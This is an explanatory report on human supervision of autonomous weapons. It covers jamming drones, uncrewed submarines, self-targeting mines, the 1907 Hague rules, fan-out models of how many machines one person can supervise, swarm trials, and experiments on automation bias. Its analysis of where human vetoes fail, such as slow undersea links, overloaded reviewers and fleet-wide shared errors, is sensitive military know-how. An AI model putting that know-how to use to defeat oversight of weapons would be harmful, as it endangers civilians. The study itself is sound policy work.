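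If an enemy radio changes frequency many times a second, an operator can't approve or veto each response in time. The operator can instead decide beforehand which frequencies the system may jam, how strongly, where and for how long, and put some signals off limits, such as those of emergency services, civil aviation and friendly drones. During the operation, the operator watches the overall effects and switches the system off if something goes wrong. Afterwards, staff can check the logs and correct the library.

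Most people would not accept control this loose for a missile. It is easier to justify for jamming because the immediate effect usually ends when the transmission does. That justification fails if the same software guides an explosive weapon to the source of a signal, as in the Harpy's attacks on radars, because a wrong classification then destroys something.

Jamming can have lethal effects too. Colonel Vadym Sukharevskyi, the commander of Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, said that Ukrainian jamming frequently interferes with Ukrainian drones. An autonomous jammer could cut off a friendly drone before its supervisor noticed. A drone set to return when it loses contact would abandon its attack, while one set to continue would go on with its operator unable to stop it.

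## Why is human supervision hardest under water?

Seawater blocks radio everywhere, while a jammer blocks it only where its noise is strong enough. Submarines have always spent long periods out of contact with headquarters, so navies put the people who decide on attacks inside the submarine, beside its sensors. The submarines that normally fire the US Navy's Mk 48 torpedo have crews of 100 to 140, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. and UK navies successfully launch 3,700-pound submarine-sinking torpedo* (2026). The supervisor of an uncrewed submarine has to work from a ship or a base, over whatever link the water allows.

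### How far signals travel in seawater

Salt water conducts electricity and absorbs radio waves quickly. *Low-Complexity RSS-based Underwater Localization with Unknown Transmit Power* (2026) gives the loss as about 100 decibels per metre at 10 megahertz, and up to 1,000 at the 2.4 gigahertz that Wi-Fi uses. Every 10 decibels of loss cuts the power to a tenth, so a 10-megahertz signal keeps a ten-billionth of its power after one metre.

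Radio at much lower frequencies goes deeper. According to the electronics magazine Silicon Chip, a 10-hertz signal travels 440 metres through seawater before it loses 50 decibels. But Omeke, Abubakar and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning for the Internet of Underwater Things*, put the data rate at such frequencies in bits per minute, which is enough for only a short code. A submerged submarine can receive these signals on a long trailing antenna but cannot send them, because, according to Silicon Chip, that would take an impossibly long antenna and too much power.

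Blue-green light carries far more data but usually fades within 10 to 20 metres. Over longer distances, only sound is practical. It travels at about 1,500 metres a second, and its data rate falls with distance. The table shows typical data rates for sound, taken from *State-of-the-Art Underwater Vehicles and Technologies Enabling Smart Ocean* (2024), a survey of underwater equipment, and the time needed to send a one-megabyte image at each rate.

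| Distance | Typical data rate for sound | Time to send one megabyte |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 km | At most 100 kilobits a second | At least 80 seconds |
| 1 to 5 km | About 20 kilobits a second | About 7 minutes |
| 5 to 100 km | About 10 kilobits a second | About 13 minutes |
| Over 100 km | At most 1 kilobit a second | At least 2 hours 13 minutes |

These rates are probably optimistic for a weapon at sea. The same survey gives only tens to hundreds of bits a second for the low-pitched sound that travels tens of kilometres. At 100 bits a second, the image would take about 22 hours to send. *Towards a Connected Heterogeneous All-Medium Integrated Network (CHAIN) for Converged Connectivity* (2026) gives a few kilobits a second at long range. Conditions also vary from day to day. Omeke and colleagues describe how temperature, salt and pressure bend the path of sound, and echoes from the surface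 and the seabed blur the signal.

Using sound can also reveal the vehicle to anyone listening. In *Joint Optimization of Cooperation Efficiency and Communication Covertness for Target Detection*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) say that this is why underwater vehicles mostly operate independently, without sharing what they detect. Engineers can hide a transmission by lowering its power, spreading it over many frequencies or making it resemble background noise. But a quieter signal doesn't travel as far, so staying hidden makes the link even worse than the table suggests.

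### What a supervisor 15 kilometres away can check

Suppose an uncrewed submarine detects a sound that its software classifies as an enemy submarine. Its supervisor is on a ship 15 kilometres away, and the sound link between them carries one kilobit a second, a rate within the range of published figures.

The vehicle sends an alert with the contact's position, course and supposed type. An alert of 200 characters takes 1.6 seconds to transmit and 10 seconds to arrive, and the supervisor's answer takes another 10 seconds to come back. If the vehicle fires as it sends the alert, a 40-knot torpedo travels about 410 metres in the 20 seconds the signals spend in the water. If the supervisor also takes 30 seconds to decide, the torpedo has travelled a little over a kilometre by the time the order to stop reaches the vehicle. Against a target five kilometres away, that is early enough to stop the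 attack, as long as the vehicle can still send commands to its torpedo.

A veto is still possible despite the delay, but it is much harder for the supervisor to know whether to use it. A one-megabyte sensor image would take about 2 hours 13 minutes to send. A ship moving at 15 knots covers about 62 kilometres in that time, so the supervisor would have to decide long before seeing the image.

From the alert alone, the supervisor can check that the reported position is inside the permitted area, that no friendly submarine should be there, and that the orders to attack still stand. These checks help because a vehicle that has been submerged for a week may not have received word that a friendly submarine has changed its route or that a ceasefire has begun. But the alert contains almost none of the evidence behind the machine's conclusion, so the supervisor cannot check that the sound came from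 an enemy submarine or notice another vessel that the software missed. The drone supervisor who sees only a symbol marked "hostile vehicle" has the same problem.

The vehicle could send a summary instead of an image. Submarines produce characteristic tones, and a list of the 50 loudest, at 24 bits each, would take just over a second to send. An experienced sonar analyst might see that the tones don't fit the software's label. But the software would also choose which tones to report, so if it had mistakenly combined the sounds of two vessels, the analyst would probably receive tones from both.

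A relay can greatly improve the link. A buoy within a kilometre of the vehicle could receive the same image in about 80 seconds and pass it on by satellite. In 2025 the Royal Navy controlled its uncrewed submarine XV Excalibur in British waters from Australia, 10,000 miles away, according to Tom's Hardware. Satellite signals cannot reach a submerged hull, so control over such a distance requires an antenna at the surface or a relay. Either may be fine in a friendly bay but could give the vehicle away near an enemy port. The CHAIN paper lists surface relays that work reliably in realistic seas as an unsolved problem.

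The vehicle could also follow its target, then surface to ask for approval. The operator could then see more evidence, but the vehicle might lose the target or reveal itself while it waited.

Unlike a jammed drone, a submerged vehicle may still be able to receive orders over the one-way radio link when it cannot send an alert. Headquarters could therefore broadcast a recall to all its vehicles when a war ends, without making any of them transmit. It could also keep their weapons inactive until a broadcast switches them on for a few hours. Human approval would then cover a period of attacks rather than a particular target.

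### What navies have announced, and what they have done

Orca, built by Boeing, is the US Navy's largest uncrewed submarine. It is 85 feet (26 metres) long and has a 34-foot payload bay, according to ExecutiveGov's *Top 5 UUV and USV Use Cases at the Navy* (2026). Its stated missions are reconnaissance, covert minelaying and seabed warfare, and it is due to support strikes later. The Navy accepted the first test vehicle in December 2023 and plans to fund two more in the 2027 financial year and 16 through 2031. The programme is about five years late, according to Soha's *Cuộc đua vũ khí dưới đáy biển*, a Vietnamese news article that cites the US Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency. In the same article, Bruce Jones of the Brookings Institution says the United States has no programme that deploys underwater drones on a large scale, though this could change quickly.

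Australia's Ghost Shark is closer to regular service. The government signed a five-year, A$1.7 billion contract with Anduril, and the defence minister said the navy would acquire "dozens", according to Breaking Defense. Army Recognition's *Australian Navy Fields Ghost Shark XL-AUV* (2026) reports that the unit operating the vehicles started work on 14 April 2026. Its stated missions are surveillance and strike. When minister Pat Conroy presented the first prototype, he said it could carry weapons but gave no details, according to the defence publisher Janes.

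China has at least five models of large uncrewed underwater vehicle in service or development, according to Sullivan (2026), in *Uncrewed and Undersea*. It showed two of these, the AJX002 and the HSU100, at a parade in Beijing in September 2025. The official commentary called the AJX002 a minelaying system, though Janes considers its exact mission unclear. Naval News' *China’s New Giant Underwater Drone Increases Naval Mine Threat Around Taiwan* estimates its range at 1,000 nautical miles or more and sees no sensors on it that could detect an enemy ship. The HSU100 has sonar along its sides. Covert Shores' *Chinese XLUUVs* reports that two vehicles 45 metres long are in sea trials and expects China to arm its large vehicles with torpedoes before other countries arm theirs.

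The clearest public test of a weapon took place in Scotland on 13 September 2026, when the British and US navies launched an exercise version of the Mk 48 torpedo from the uncrewed submarine Excalibur. No uncrewed submarine had launched this torpedo before. Excalibur has no torpedo tubes, so it carried the Mk 48 in a cradle under its hull. The test showed that the two navies' hardware and software are compatible. The next phase, with Anduril's Dive-XL vehicle, is meant to address command and control and tactical use. Anduril also makes Copperhead, an autonomous underwater vehicle that can carry an explosive and that Dive-XL can release, according to SlashGear's *The US Navy Wants This Autonomous Sub For Deploying Heavy Payloads*.

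Much less is public about who would authorise an attack. *Ghost Shark and the Undersea Autonomy Race*, a newsletter article, calls the vehicle's command arrangements opaque. *SOF Week 2026* (Camargos Pereira, 2026) quotes Captain James Clark, the head of a US naval special warfare task force, as saying that the "human is going to tell the machine" what to do and how. This could mean that a person picks each target, or that a person sends the vehicle out with a list of target types and a map.

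The commentary at the Beijing parade claimed that the uncrewed vehicles on display were capable of "autonomous detection and identification" and networked attack, according to a transcript in *Chinese Unmanned Underwater Vehicles (UUV)*, a forum thread. The commentary covered several kinds of vehicle together, so it is weak evidence about any one of them. It also did not describe what the crews ashore would decide.

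A minelaying submarine may not need to choose targets. It can drop its mines at coordinates a person entered before the mission, and each mine then reacts to whatever passes. Naval News makes this point about the AJX002, which it regards as a simple transport for an "intelligent weapon".

### Mines that choose their own targets

The US Navy had such a weapon during the Cold War. The Mk 60 CAPTOR was a torpedo in a capsule, which an aircraft, ship or submarine laid in deep water, anchored to the seabed. According to VP-4 Association's *Mk 60 Captor Mine*, a page on a naval veterans' site, it lay dormant and monitored underwater sound, ignoring surface vessels and the sound signatures of friendly submarines. When it detected a hostile submarine, it released the torpedo to attack it.

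Nobody approved these attacks or could veto them, so CAPTOR belongs near the top of the ten-level scale of automation that Sheridan and Verplank developed for undersea vehicles. People controlled the mine only through earlier decisions about where to lay it, how long to delay arming it, and which sounds its software should ignore. If the mine classified every submarine missing from its sound library as hostile, these decisions might not prevent an attack on a neutral country's submarine.

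The Navy withdrew CAPTOR in 2001, but in 2018 it began work on Hammerhead, another torpedo in an anchored capsule, according to Seapower's *Navy Is Pushing Advances in Offensive Mine Warfare*. The Navy wants Hammerhead to "detect, classify, and defeat" submarines, Janes reports, and plans to have an uncrewed underwater vehicle lay it. The Navy officially calls the weapon a mine. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons excludes mines, so if that label decides whether the directive applies, Hammerhead would not need the directive's senior review. An uncrewed submarine that fired the same torpedo at a target it had selected itself would fall under the directive, although the effect on the target would be much the same.

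### What the 1907 rules control

States agreed on rules for weapons that act after their users have left long before they had software. The Hague Convention VIII of 1907 bans three kinds of weapon in its first article, as the text in the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library shows:

- floating contact mines, unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them loses control of them;
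- anchored contact mines that stay dangerous after breaking loose;
- torpedoes that stay dangerous after missing their target.

The second article forbids laying contact mines off an enemy's coast and ports solely to intercept commercial shipping.

The treaty limits how long a mine stays dangerous and requires it to stay where its user placed it and become harmless if it fails. It does not require anyone to decide on each attack, which would be impossible for a mine that explodes when a hull touches it. The ICRC has proposed similar limits on the area and duration of autonomous weapons' use.

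These limits have little to do with whether the weapon hits the right target. An anchored mine that works as designed complies with the first article even if it sinks a hospital ship. The rule on commercial shipping does concern the target, but the word "solely" weakens it because a state can claim to comply by naming any military purpose.

The treaty also has a narrow legal reach. *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, an article on its history, concludes that the treaty has never strictly applied in any war since 1907 and that it effectively excludes modern influence mines, which react to a ship's sound, magnetism or pressure without contact. CAPTOR was an influence mine. The article nevertheless finds that the treaty has shaped customary law, the unwritten rules that states follow because they consider them binding. So the treaty is more useful as a model for controlling unsupervised weapons than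 for settling what an uncrewed submarine may do.

The model is hard to apply to a moving vehicle. An anchor keeps a mine where its user put it, but a vehicle with a range of 1,000 nautical miles could reach any point within 500 and return, an area of about 2.7 million square kilometres in open ocean. A boundary in its software could replace the anchor, but satellite navigation doesn't work under water, so the vehicle has to estimate its position and may drift out of the area without detecting it. The treaty's one-hour limit is easier to copy. A designer could make a vehicle disarm its weapons after a set time without contact, which is also an option for drones that lose their link.

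### Few civilians, but serious mistakes

Much of the sea is still a better place for an autonomous weapon than a town or a road, because very few civilians travel under water and a military submarine is a military object by nature. An anti-submarine weapon in deep water therefore comes close to meeting the conditions under which the ICRC would permit autonomy.

Encounters can also be slow. If a vehicle detects a submarine 10 kilometres away that is approaching at 5 knots, it has about 65 minutes before they meet, while a drone supervisor often has only seconds. In that time, the vehicle could send almost five one-megabyte images at 10 kilobits a second, but only half of one at one kilobit a second. A navy that accepted the risk of revealing its vehicle could then give the supervisor evidence to judge.

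This argument is much weaker for weapons aimed at surface ships, many of which carry civilians. The Beijing commentary described the parade's uncrewed vessels as suited to covert blockade, and Naval News expects the AJX002 to matter most around Taiwan. Mines there would lie near cargo ships and ferries, and no supervisor would be able to tell those vessels apart from warships.

Even in deep water, the software has to identify its target mainly by sound. Ships, waves and animals all make noise, and Omeke and colleagues note that colonies of snapping shrimp can exceed 200 decibels at close range (on the underwater scale, which differs from the one for air). Over a long mission, even a small error rate can lead to several wrong attacks. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a weapon hears 500 vessels in six months, five of them enemy submarines. If it recognises all five and mistakes only 1%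 of the rest for enemy submarines, it attacks about five other vessels, so about half its attacks are wrong. A person could carefully examine ten alerts in six months, but only if the weapon could send them the evidence.

A mistake could also have consequences far beyond the vessel. A state that lost a submarine carrying nuclear missiles might believe an enemy had begun to destroy its deterrent. Undersea cables carry 99% of intercontinental data traffic, according to Omeke and colleagues, and a misplaced mine or seabed vehicle could cut one. *Ghost Shark and the Undersea Autonomy Race* adds that rivals may be unable to tell whether a vehicle is watching, laying something or preparing an attack. But it also says such vehicles can be stabilising if they help a navy see what is happening and spread its risks.

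A supervisor could do little to calm a crisis that began this way. If the vehicle stays silent to avoid detection, its own government may learn of the attack from the other side, and will not know what the vehicle detected or why it fired until it surfaces or returns. If the vehicle sinks with its target, the government may never find out, and would have little evidence that the attack was an accident.

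## How many weapons can one person supervise?

A supervisor with a perfect link and a clear picture of the target can still run out of time. A single attack may unfold faster than a person can react, or too many attacks may come up at once for one person to look at them all. Both problems push militaries towards autonomy, but they have different remedies.

The Phalanx gun was built to fire automatically because anti-ship missiles arrive so quickly. Suppose a missile skims the waves at 300 metres a second and reaches the ship 67 seconds after radar first detects it, 20 kilometres away. If the gun can hit it only within the last 1.5 kilometres, the engagement has to fit into five seconds, or less than two if the missile flies three times as fast. An operator who had to approve each burst would spend most of that time reading the display. The crew therefore decides beforehand when to switch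 the gun to automatic, and can do little during the engagement except stop it. Longer-range defences leave slightly more time. Operators of the US Army's Patriot missile system had about 15 seconds to veto an engagement during the Iraq war, according to *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007).

Supervising many drones is hard even when each decision leaves plenty of time. A drone can circle for ten minutes while somebody studies its target, but one person can't study the targets of a hundred drones at once. Cummings and colleagues noted that the Predator and the Shadow, two US drones, each needed a crew of two. At that rate, a thousand drones in the air would need 2,000 people. The US military wanted one person to run several drones instead.

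Adding people lets a military review more targets, since two reviewers can look at twice as many as one, but it doesn't speed up reactions. Ten operators watching one missile react no faster than one. The speed argument for automatic ship defence therefore doesn't apply to a large fleet of slow drones, where a military could keep human review by paying for more reviewers.

### The scale the Pentagon is planning for

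On 30 September 2026, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to build and supply autonomous and robotic systems for the whole US military. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* quotes him as saying, "Today we need both quality and quantity." MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command* reports that the command would have "service-like authorities", or some of the powers of an armed service.

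A Pentagon memo of 30 November sets 1 October 2027 as the target for the Autonomous Warfare Command to reach "initial operational capability", when it should be able to start work. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, quotes the command's approved mission, which includes building "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" and "winning the cost exchange", or making an enemy spend more on each clash than the United States does.

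The command is still a proposal. According to The National Law Review, the president can create it on his own authority and then notify Congress, but the Senate would have to confirm its commander, and the budget and purchasing powers Hegseth described may need legislation. A Senate bill would authorise a similar command with more limited purchasing powers. Meanwhile, the Army has ordered faster fielding of autonomous combat vehicles, reconnaissance systems and weapons such as artillery and missiles by the 2028 financial year.

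These plans are good evidence that the Pentagon wants large numbers of autonomous systems. They give little indication of how many weapons each person would supervise, because the mission statement covers production and cost but sets no ratio of people to machines.

### The fan-out estimate

Robotics researchers use the term *fan-out* for the number of robots one person can run at once. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003), estimate it from neglect time and interaction time. Neglect time is how long a robot can work alone before its performance falls below an acceptable level, and interaction time is how long a person needs to bring it back up.

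Fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) ÷ interaction time

A drone that can fly alone for nine minutes (its neglect time) and then needs one minute of attention uses a tenth of a person's time, so one person can run ten. A person can drive only one ordinary car at a time because its neglect time is almost zero.

The formula can mislead designers who look at neglect time alone. Olsen and Goodrich point out that a slower robot has a longer neglect time because it takes longer to reach the next obstacle, but it also gets less done. Very detailed instructions might also let a robot work alone for longer, but writing them could take up all the time saved. In *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (2005), Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues used the same approach to work out which combinations of robots one person could manage.

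Olsen and Wood tested the equation in *Fan-out* (2004) by having eight people race to find ten targets in simulated mazes. Each person had 18 robots, more than anyone could use, and the researchers counted how many were active on average.

| Type of robot | Active robots, 35% obstacles | Active robots, 22% obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Stops at an obstacle | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Bounces off and keeps trying | 2.9 | 3.4 |
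| Plans a route around obstacles it can detect | 5.1 | 9.1 |

Smarter robots and easier mazes both raised fan-out. A smaller screen, which forced people to scroll, cut fan-out for the planning robots in the harder maze from 5.1 to 4.0. When Olsen and Wood tripled the speed of the simplest robots, fan-out fell from 2.5 to 0.9, so a person could not keep even one robot moving all the time. Speed and mass therefore make each other harder to manage, because a faster machine runs into its next problem sooner.

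### Why people manage fewer than the formula suggests

The basic formula assumes that a person attends to each robot as soon as it needs help. In practice, a robot may have to wait because the operator is busy with another one or has not noticed the problem. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add this waiting time to the interaction time:

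Fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

The waits were measured in an experiment in which 12 people each supervised four simulated drones on a mission to destroy air defences. Three people used each of the four versions of the software. In the most automated version, the drones armed and fired by themselves unless the operator vetoed this within 30 seconds.

Waits in the queue averaged 35 seconds, while waits caused by the operator not noticing a problem averaged 264 seconds. Counting all the waits lowered the estimated number of drones one person could supervise by 36% to 67%, depending on the software. The drop was still 36% with the veto, which should have removed most of the queueing. These percentages are rough because only three people used each version. But the largest delay came from operators not noticing problems, which matters because a supervisor can't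 veto an attack they haven't noticed.

More help from the software did not always free up users' attention. One version recommended ways to avoid busy periods, but they became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they lost track of the drones.

*Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) also suggests that the usual estimates are too high. In its study, the two most common fan-out models both overestimated how many robots people managed. The paper separates how long a robot can work alone from how long its operator thinks it can. The wider the gap between the two, the further people fell short of the number the robots' ability would allow.

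Cummings and colleagues compared earlier experiments and found that one person could handle about four or five vehicles when software did part of the navigation and the operator approved its mission decisions. The number rose to between eight and twelve with more automation. The highest figure came from a simulation with Tomahawk cruise missiles, which flew and navigated by themselves, though the researchers classified its operators as still approving mission decisions. By automating the flying, a military may therefore be able to let each person supervise considerably more weapons without giving up approval of targets.

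This comparison has limits. All the experiments took place in simulators, and the researchers assigned the levels of automation afterwards. Operators also did different tasks in each study, and observers often judged their performance without a common measure.

Fan-out also doesn't measure how well a supervisor can catch wrong attacks. A drone heading for a bus full of civilians may show no drop in measured performance, so its neglect time has not run out and nothing prompts the supervisor to look. Someone who can keep twelve weapons on schedule may be able to check far fewer targets.

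### What the swarm trials tested

An operator can run many more robots by giving orders to groups of them. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), a paper on software for offensive swarms, explains that when robots work independently, the operator's effort grows in proportion to their number. If one order directs many robots, the operator spends less time on each.

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tested human supervision of robot swarms in mock urban areas at military training sites. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (2023) reports that one commander could complete missions with a swarm of 100 ground and air robots of different types. The commander's estimated workload often crossed the overload threshold, but only briefly. In one particularly demanding multi-day exercise, it was above the threshold only 3% of the time, according to IEEE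 Spectrum.

Julie Adams, one of the researchers, told Oregon State University that the commanders selected a "play", like a quarterback in American football, and made small adjustments. They did not steer individual vehicles. Choosing a play can take about the same effort for 100 robots as for 50, but twice as many proposed targets need twice as many reviews. The trials are strong evidence that one person can direct a large swarm, but much weaker evidence that one person can check the targets a large armed swarm proposes.

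In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue that people should not aim to check everything. They say that the human role moves from control to command as robots become more autonomous, and that "meaningful human control" assumes micro-management. Commanders already give soldiers a purpose and limits, then trust them to act on their own initiative.

The analogy works well for choosing a route or deciding which drone searches which street, but it is less convincing for choosing whom to attack. Australian doctrine, which Hepworth and colleagues cite, ties trust to competence in the assigned task. A soldier who sees children climbing out of a truck can understand why the order to attack trucks no longer fits, but a drone that recognises only the truck's shape lacks that competence.

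### Twenty drones and one reviewer

In an example with invented numbers, one person reviews attacks proposed by twenty drones. Each drone proposes an attack every ten minutes, which makes 120 proposals an hour. If each review takes 45 seconds, reviewing an hour's proposals would take 90 minutes. The reviewer gets through 80 of them in the hour and never sees the other 40.

Suppose 5% of the proposals are wrong and the reviewer catches 80% of the wrong ones they see. The 80 reviewed proposals include four wrong ones, and the reviewer misses 0.8 of these on average. The 40 unreviewed proposals include two wrong ones and 38 correct ones. The outcome for these 40 depends on what the drones do when nobody answers.

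| Arrangement | Wrong attacks an hour | Correct attacks an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | 0.8 | 76 |
| Veto | 2.8 | 114 |
| No review | 6 | 114 |

Requiring approval blocks the 38 correct attacks that the reviewer had no time to see, while a veto lets them go ahead, along with two more wrong ones. The calculation assumes that the reviewer never rejects a correct attack and that any veto reaches the drone in time. Whether 38 more correct attacks justify two more mistakes depends on what the drones hit. A commander might accept the mistakes if they destroy empty trucks, but might have to stop the operation if they destroy buses.

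By the fan-out formula, this reviewer can handle 13 drones, because each takes 45 seconds in every ten minutes, but only by working without a pause. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance became significantly worse once operators were busy more than 70% of the time. At that limit, the reviewer could handle only nine drones.

Reviewing every attack would not necessarily take too many people. A thousand drones would need about 107 reviewers, each busy 70% of the time, even at the improbably high rate of six proposed attacks per drone per hour. Crewing each drone with two people would take 2,000. A military could therefore do without most of its crews and still review every attack, if the communication links worked and the drones could wait for a decision.

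With only one reviewer, commanders may instead press for faster reviews. At 30 seconds each, the reviewer could get through all 120 proposals without holding up any correct attacks. But if the faster reviews cut the share of errors caught from 80% to 53%, about 2.8 wrong attacks an hour would get through. That is no fewer than under the slower veto, even though a person would approve every attack.

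### The chance that a veto works

The calculation above assumes that every veto gets through. Suppose instead, for illustration, that the link is available for 60% of wrong attacks, that the supervisor notices the error in 80% of those, and that the supervisor stops the attack in time in 70% of the cases noticed. The supervisor then stops about 34% of wrong attacks (0.6 × 0.8 × 0.7), so the veto fails about two-thirds of the time.

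Each figure is conditional on the step before it, so the steps need not be independent. Improving one step alone may not help much. A supervisor who noticed every error would raise the result only to 0.42, because the link would still sometimes fail and some vetoes would arrive late. A perfect link would raise it to 0.56.

When the drone needs approval instead, under the same conditions, a wrong attack goes ahead only if the link works and the reviewer misses the error. The chance of that is 0.6 × 0.2, or 0.12. The reviewer has no deadline, because the drone waits for an answer. But link failures also block 40% of the correct attacks.

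A poor link can even make an overloaded supervisor appear to be coping. If only 60% of the 120 proposals arrive, the reviewer receives 72 an hour and can look at them all in 54 minutes. The queue disappears, but under a veto about four wrong attacks go ahead each hour instead of 2.8. A commander who judged supervision by the number of unanswered alerts would think it had improved.

### When a whole fleet makes the same mistake

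Six wrong proposals an hour is an average, so the errors may come in clusters rather than one every ten minutes. If the twenty drones run the same software and all encounter an unfamiliar type of tractor that the software can mistake for a missile launcher, they will probably all make that mistake within minutes of each other. Human pilots make mistakes too, but twenty of them are less likely to make the same one at the same time.

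If the drones' errors were independent, a 5% error rate would produce on average one wrong proposal among the twenty, and the chance of all twenty being wrong would be practically zero. At the other extreme, if the drones are always right or wrong together, the average is the same, but one time in twenty all of them are wrong. The reviewer would then need 15 minutes to check all twenty proposals, at 45 seconds each. If each drone attacks unless vetoed within 60 seconds, the reviewer can finish only one review in time, and at least 19 wrong attacks go ahead. If the drones needed approval instead, they would wait for the reviewer's decision.

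In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), US defence analyst Paul Scharre judged a weapon's danger partly by how much damage it could do before a person regained control. He also warned that identical weapons could fail at the same time. A person flying one drone can make one bad attack before somebody corrects them, while a fleet can repeat the error as fast as its weapons find similar targets.

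Machine learning makes a shared error harder to predict. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which cites Scharre's work, contrasts machine learning with older systems such as Patriot, whose fixed if-then rules engineers can trace after an accident. If a military moved a fleet to a region unlike the one in the software's training images, every weapon would immediately have the same weakness. An enemy that discovered what fooled one drone could use it against the rest.

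A control that stops the whole fleet helps more than twenty separate vetoes, but it works only if the supervisor recognises the first error as a shared fault, presses the control quickly, and has a link to every drone. It also stops any correct attacks the drones were about to make, so an unsure supervisor has a reason to hesitate.

### What better identification would change

Supporters of autonomy can reply that better software makes fewer mistakes and therefore needs less review. In the calculation with twenty drones, fewer mistakes would lower the 5% of proposals that are wrong, but the same number of proposals would arrive, each review would take as long, and one person could still look at only 80.

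If the error rate falls to 1%, the results improve a great deal:

| Arrangement | Wrong attacks an hour at 5% | Wrong attacks an hour at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| Veto | 2.8 | 0.56 |
| No review | 6 | 1.2 |

Better software with no review would make fewer wrong attacks than the old software with a human veto, but more than the old software with human approval. To match the old software with approval, the unreviewed software would have to be wrong in fewer than about 0.7% of cases. A military could therefore save more civilians by improving its software than by adding an overworked supervisor. But review would still remove mistakes from the better software, unless people become much worse at spotting them as errors become rarer.

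The error rate also has to be the rate in combat, where an enemy is trying to fool the software, rather than in a test. Even if the average is 1%, a shared fault could cause errors in all the drones at the same time.

The number of attacks may also increase. A force that trusted its improved software might send out 100 drones instead of 20. They would propose 600 attacks an hour, and at a 1% error rate six of those would be wrong, as many as before the software improved. One reviewer could still check only 80 proposals an hour, so the share checked by a person would fall from two-thirds to about 13%.

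## What do experiments show about people who supervise automation?

The example with twenty drones assumed that a reviewer catches 80% of the wrong attacks they look at. If the reviewer caught only 40%, wrong attacks would rise from 0.8 to 2.4 an hour under approval, and from 2.8 to 4.4 under a veto. Psychologists and engineers have spent decades studying what makes reviewers catch fewer errors, often with simulated aircraft, drones and missiles. They have found good reasons to worry about supervisors, but few of their experiments compare approval with a veto directly, and the closest ones are small.

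### Four reasons a veto can fail

Suppose the soldiers have left the truck and a family has got in, but the drone's alert still reads "military truck". A supervisor might fail to stop the attack for quite different reasons.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or the absence of an alert, instead of checking for oneself. A biased supervisor may see something in the video that could be a child but trust the machine's label and fail to use the veto, even with enough time and a clear picture.

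*Complacency* is when the supervisor barely checks the software because it has been right for weeks and there is other work to do. The supervisor then misses evidence against the attack even though it is on the screen. The habit is hard to break because checking less can be a sensible use of time when the software is nearly always right. Researchers distinguish complacency from automation bias in different ways, and some use both terms for the same behaviour.

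Attention also tends to decline during a long watch for rare events, even in people who are trying hard. Psychologists call this the *vigilance decrement*. Suppose a supervisor receives an alert every ten minutes during an eight-hour shift, and one alert in 200 is wrong. A wrong alert then comes up about once every four shifts, and the supervisor may be least attentive when it does. On the other three shifts, a supervisor who never looked at the screen would have the same record as a careful one.

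Finally, a supervisor may lose *situation awareness*, which means knowing what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. People who only receive alerts have fewer chances to build up a picture of the road and its traffic than people who search for trucks themselves, and over months they may also lose the skill of telling one vehicle from another. Such a supervisor might study the video carefully and still recognise the mistake too late or not at all.

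Shorter shifts would help a tired supervisor but would do little for one who no longer knows what an ordinary farm truck looks like on a thermal camera.

### Consent and exception with simulated drones

Engineers usually call approval "management by consent" and a veto "management by exception". Ruff, Narayanan and Draper compared them in *Human Interaction with Levels of Automation and Decision-Aid Fidelity* (2002). Twelve people supervised one, two or four simulated drones that were looking for targets. They worked manually, with software that needed their consent, and with software that went ahead unless they objected. The software's advice was always right for some people and right 95% of the time for others, and the researchers didn't tell participants which version they had.

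In one study, people performed clearly better when the automation needed their consent to act than when they used manual control or when the automation acted unless they vetoed it. But a later study by Ruff and others found no difference, according to Cummings and Mitchell in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*. They also point out that both studies applied one level of automation to the whole job, so if people do worse with a veto, the results can't show whether the cause is the automated navigation or the automated handling of targets.

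In the experiment described earlier for its waiting times, Cummings and Mitchell therefore gave everyone the same automated flying and navigation, and varied only the help with the mission itself. The 12 participants were students, reserve officer trainees and serving military personnel. After 90 to 120 minutes of training, each did two half-hour sessions, one with seven unexpected events and one with 13.

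Occasionally, a message in a chat window removed a target from the list of permitted targets. An operator who missed or forgot the message might then destroy that target. In three of the four versions of the software, the operator had to fire to make this mistake, but in the fourth, the operator only had to let the time for a veto run out.

Operators destroyed forbidden targets about 19% of the time in the busier sessions (7 of a nominal 36 chances) and about 4% of the time in the quieter ones (1 of a nominal 24). The difference was statistically significant.

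The effect of the veto is much less clear. People with a veto destroyed more forbidden targets than people using two of the other versions, but so did people who fired manually and had the plainest display. None of these differences was statistically significant, and with only three people per version, the experiment was unlikely to detect a real difference. In the busier session, true error rates of 10% with one version and 30% with another would have led to about one mistake and three mistakes on average, a gap that chance could easily produce.

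The people with a veto did best on questions about what was currently happening, though this result was also only marginally significant. They had less to do and more time to watch the screens. Cummings and Mitchell think this group was content to let the computer fire and did not check its firing against the updated list, which they describe as complacency and possibly automation bias. If so, a supervisor can follow events well and still not use that knowledge to stop an attack, and a military that tested only its supervisors' awareness would not detect the problem.

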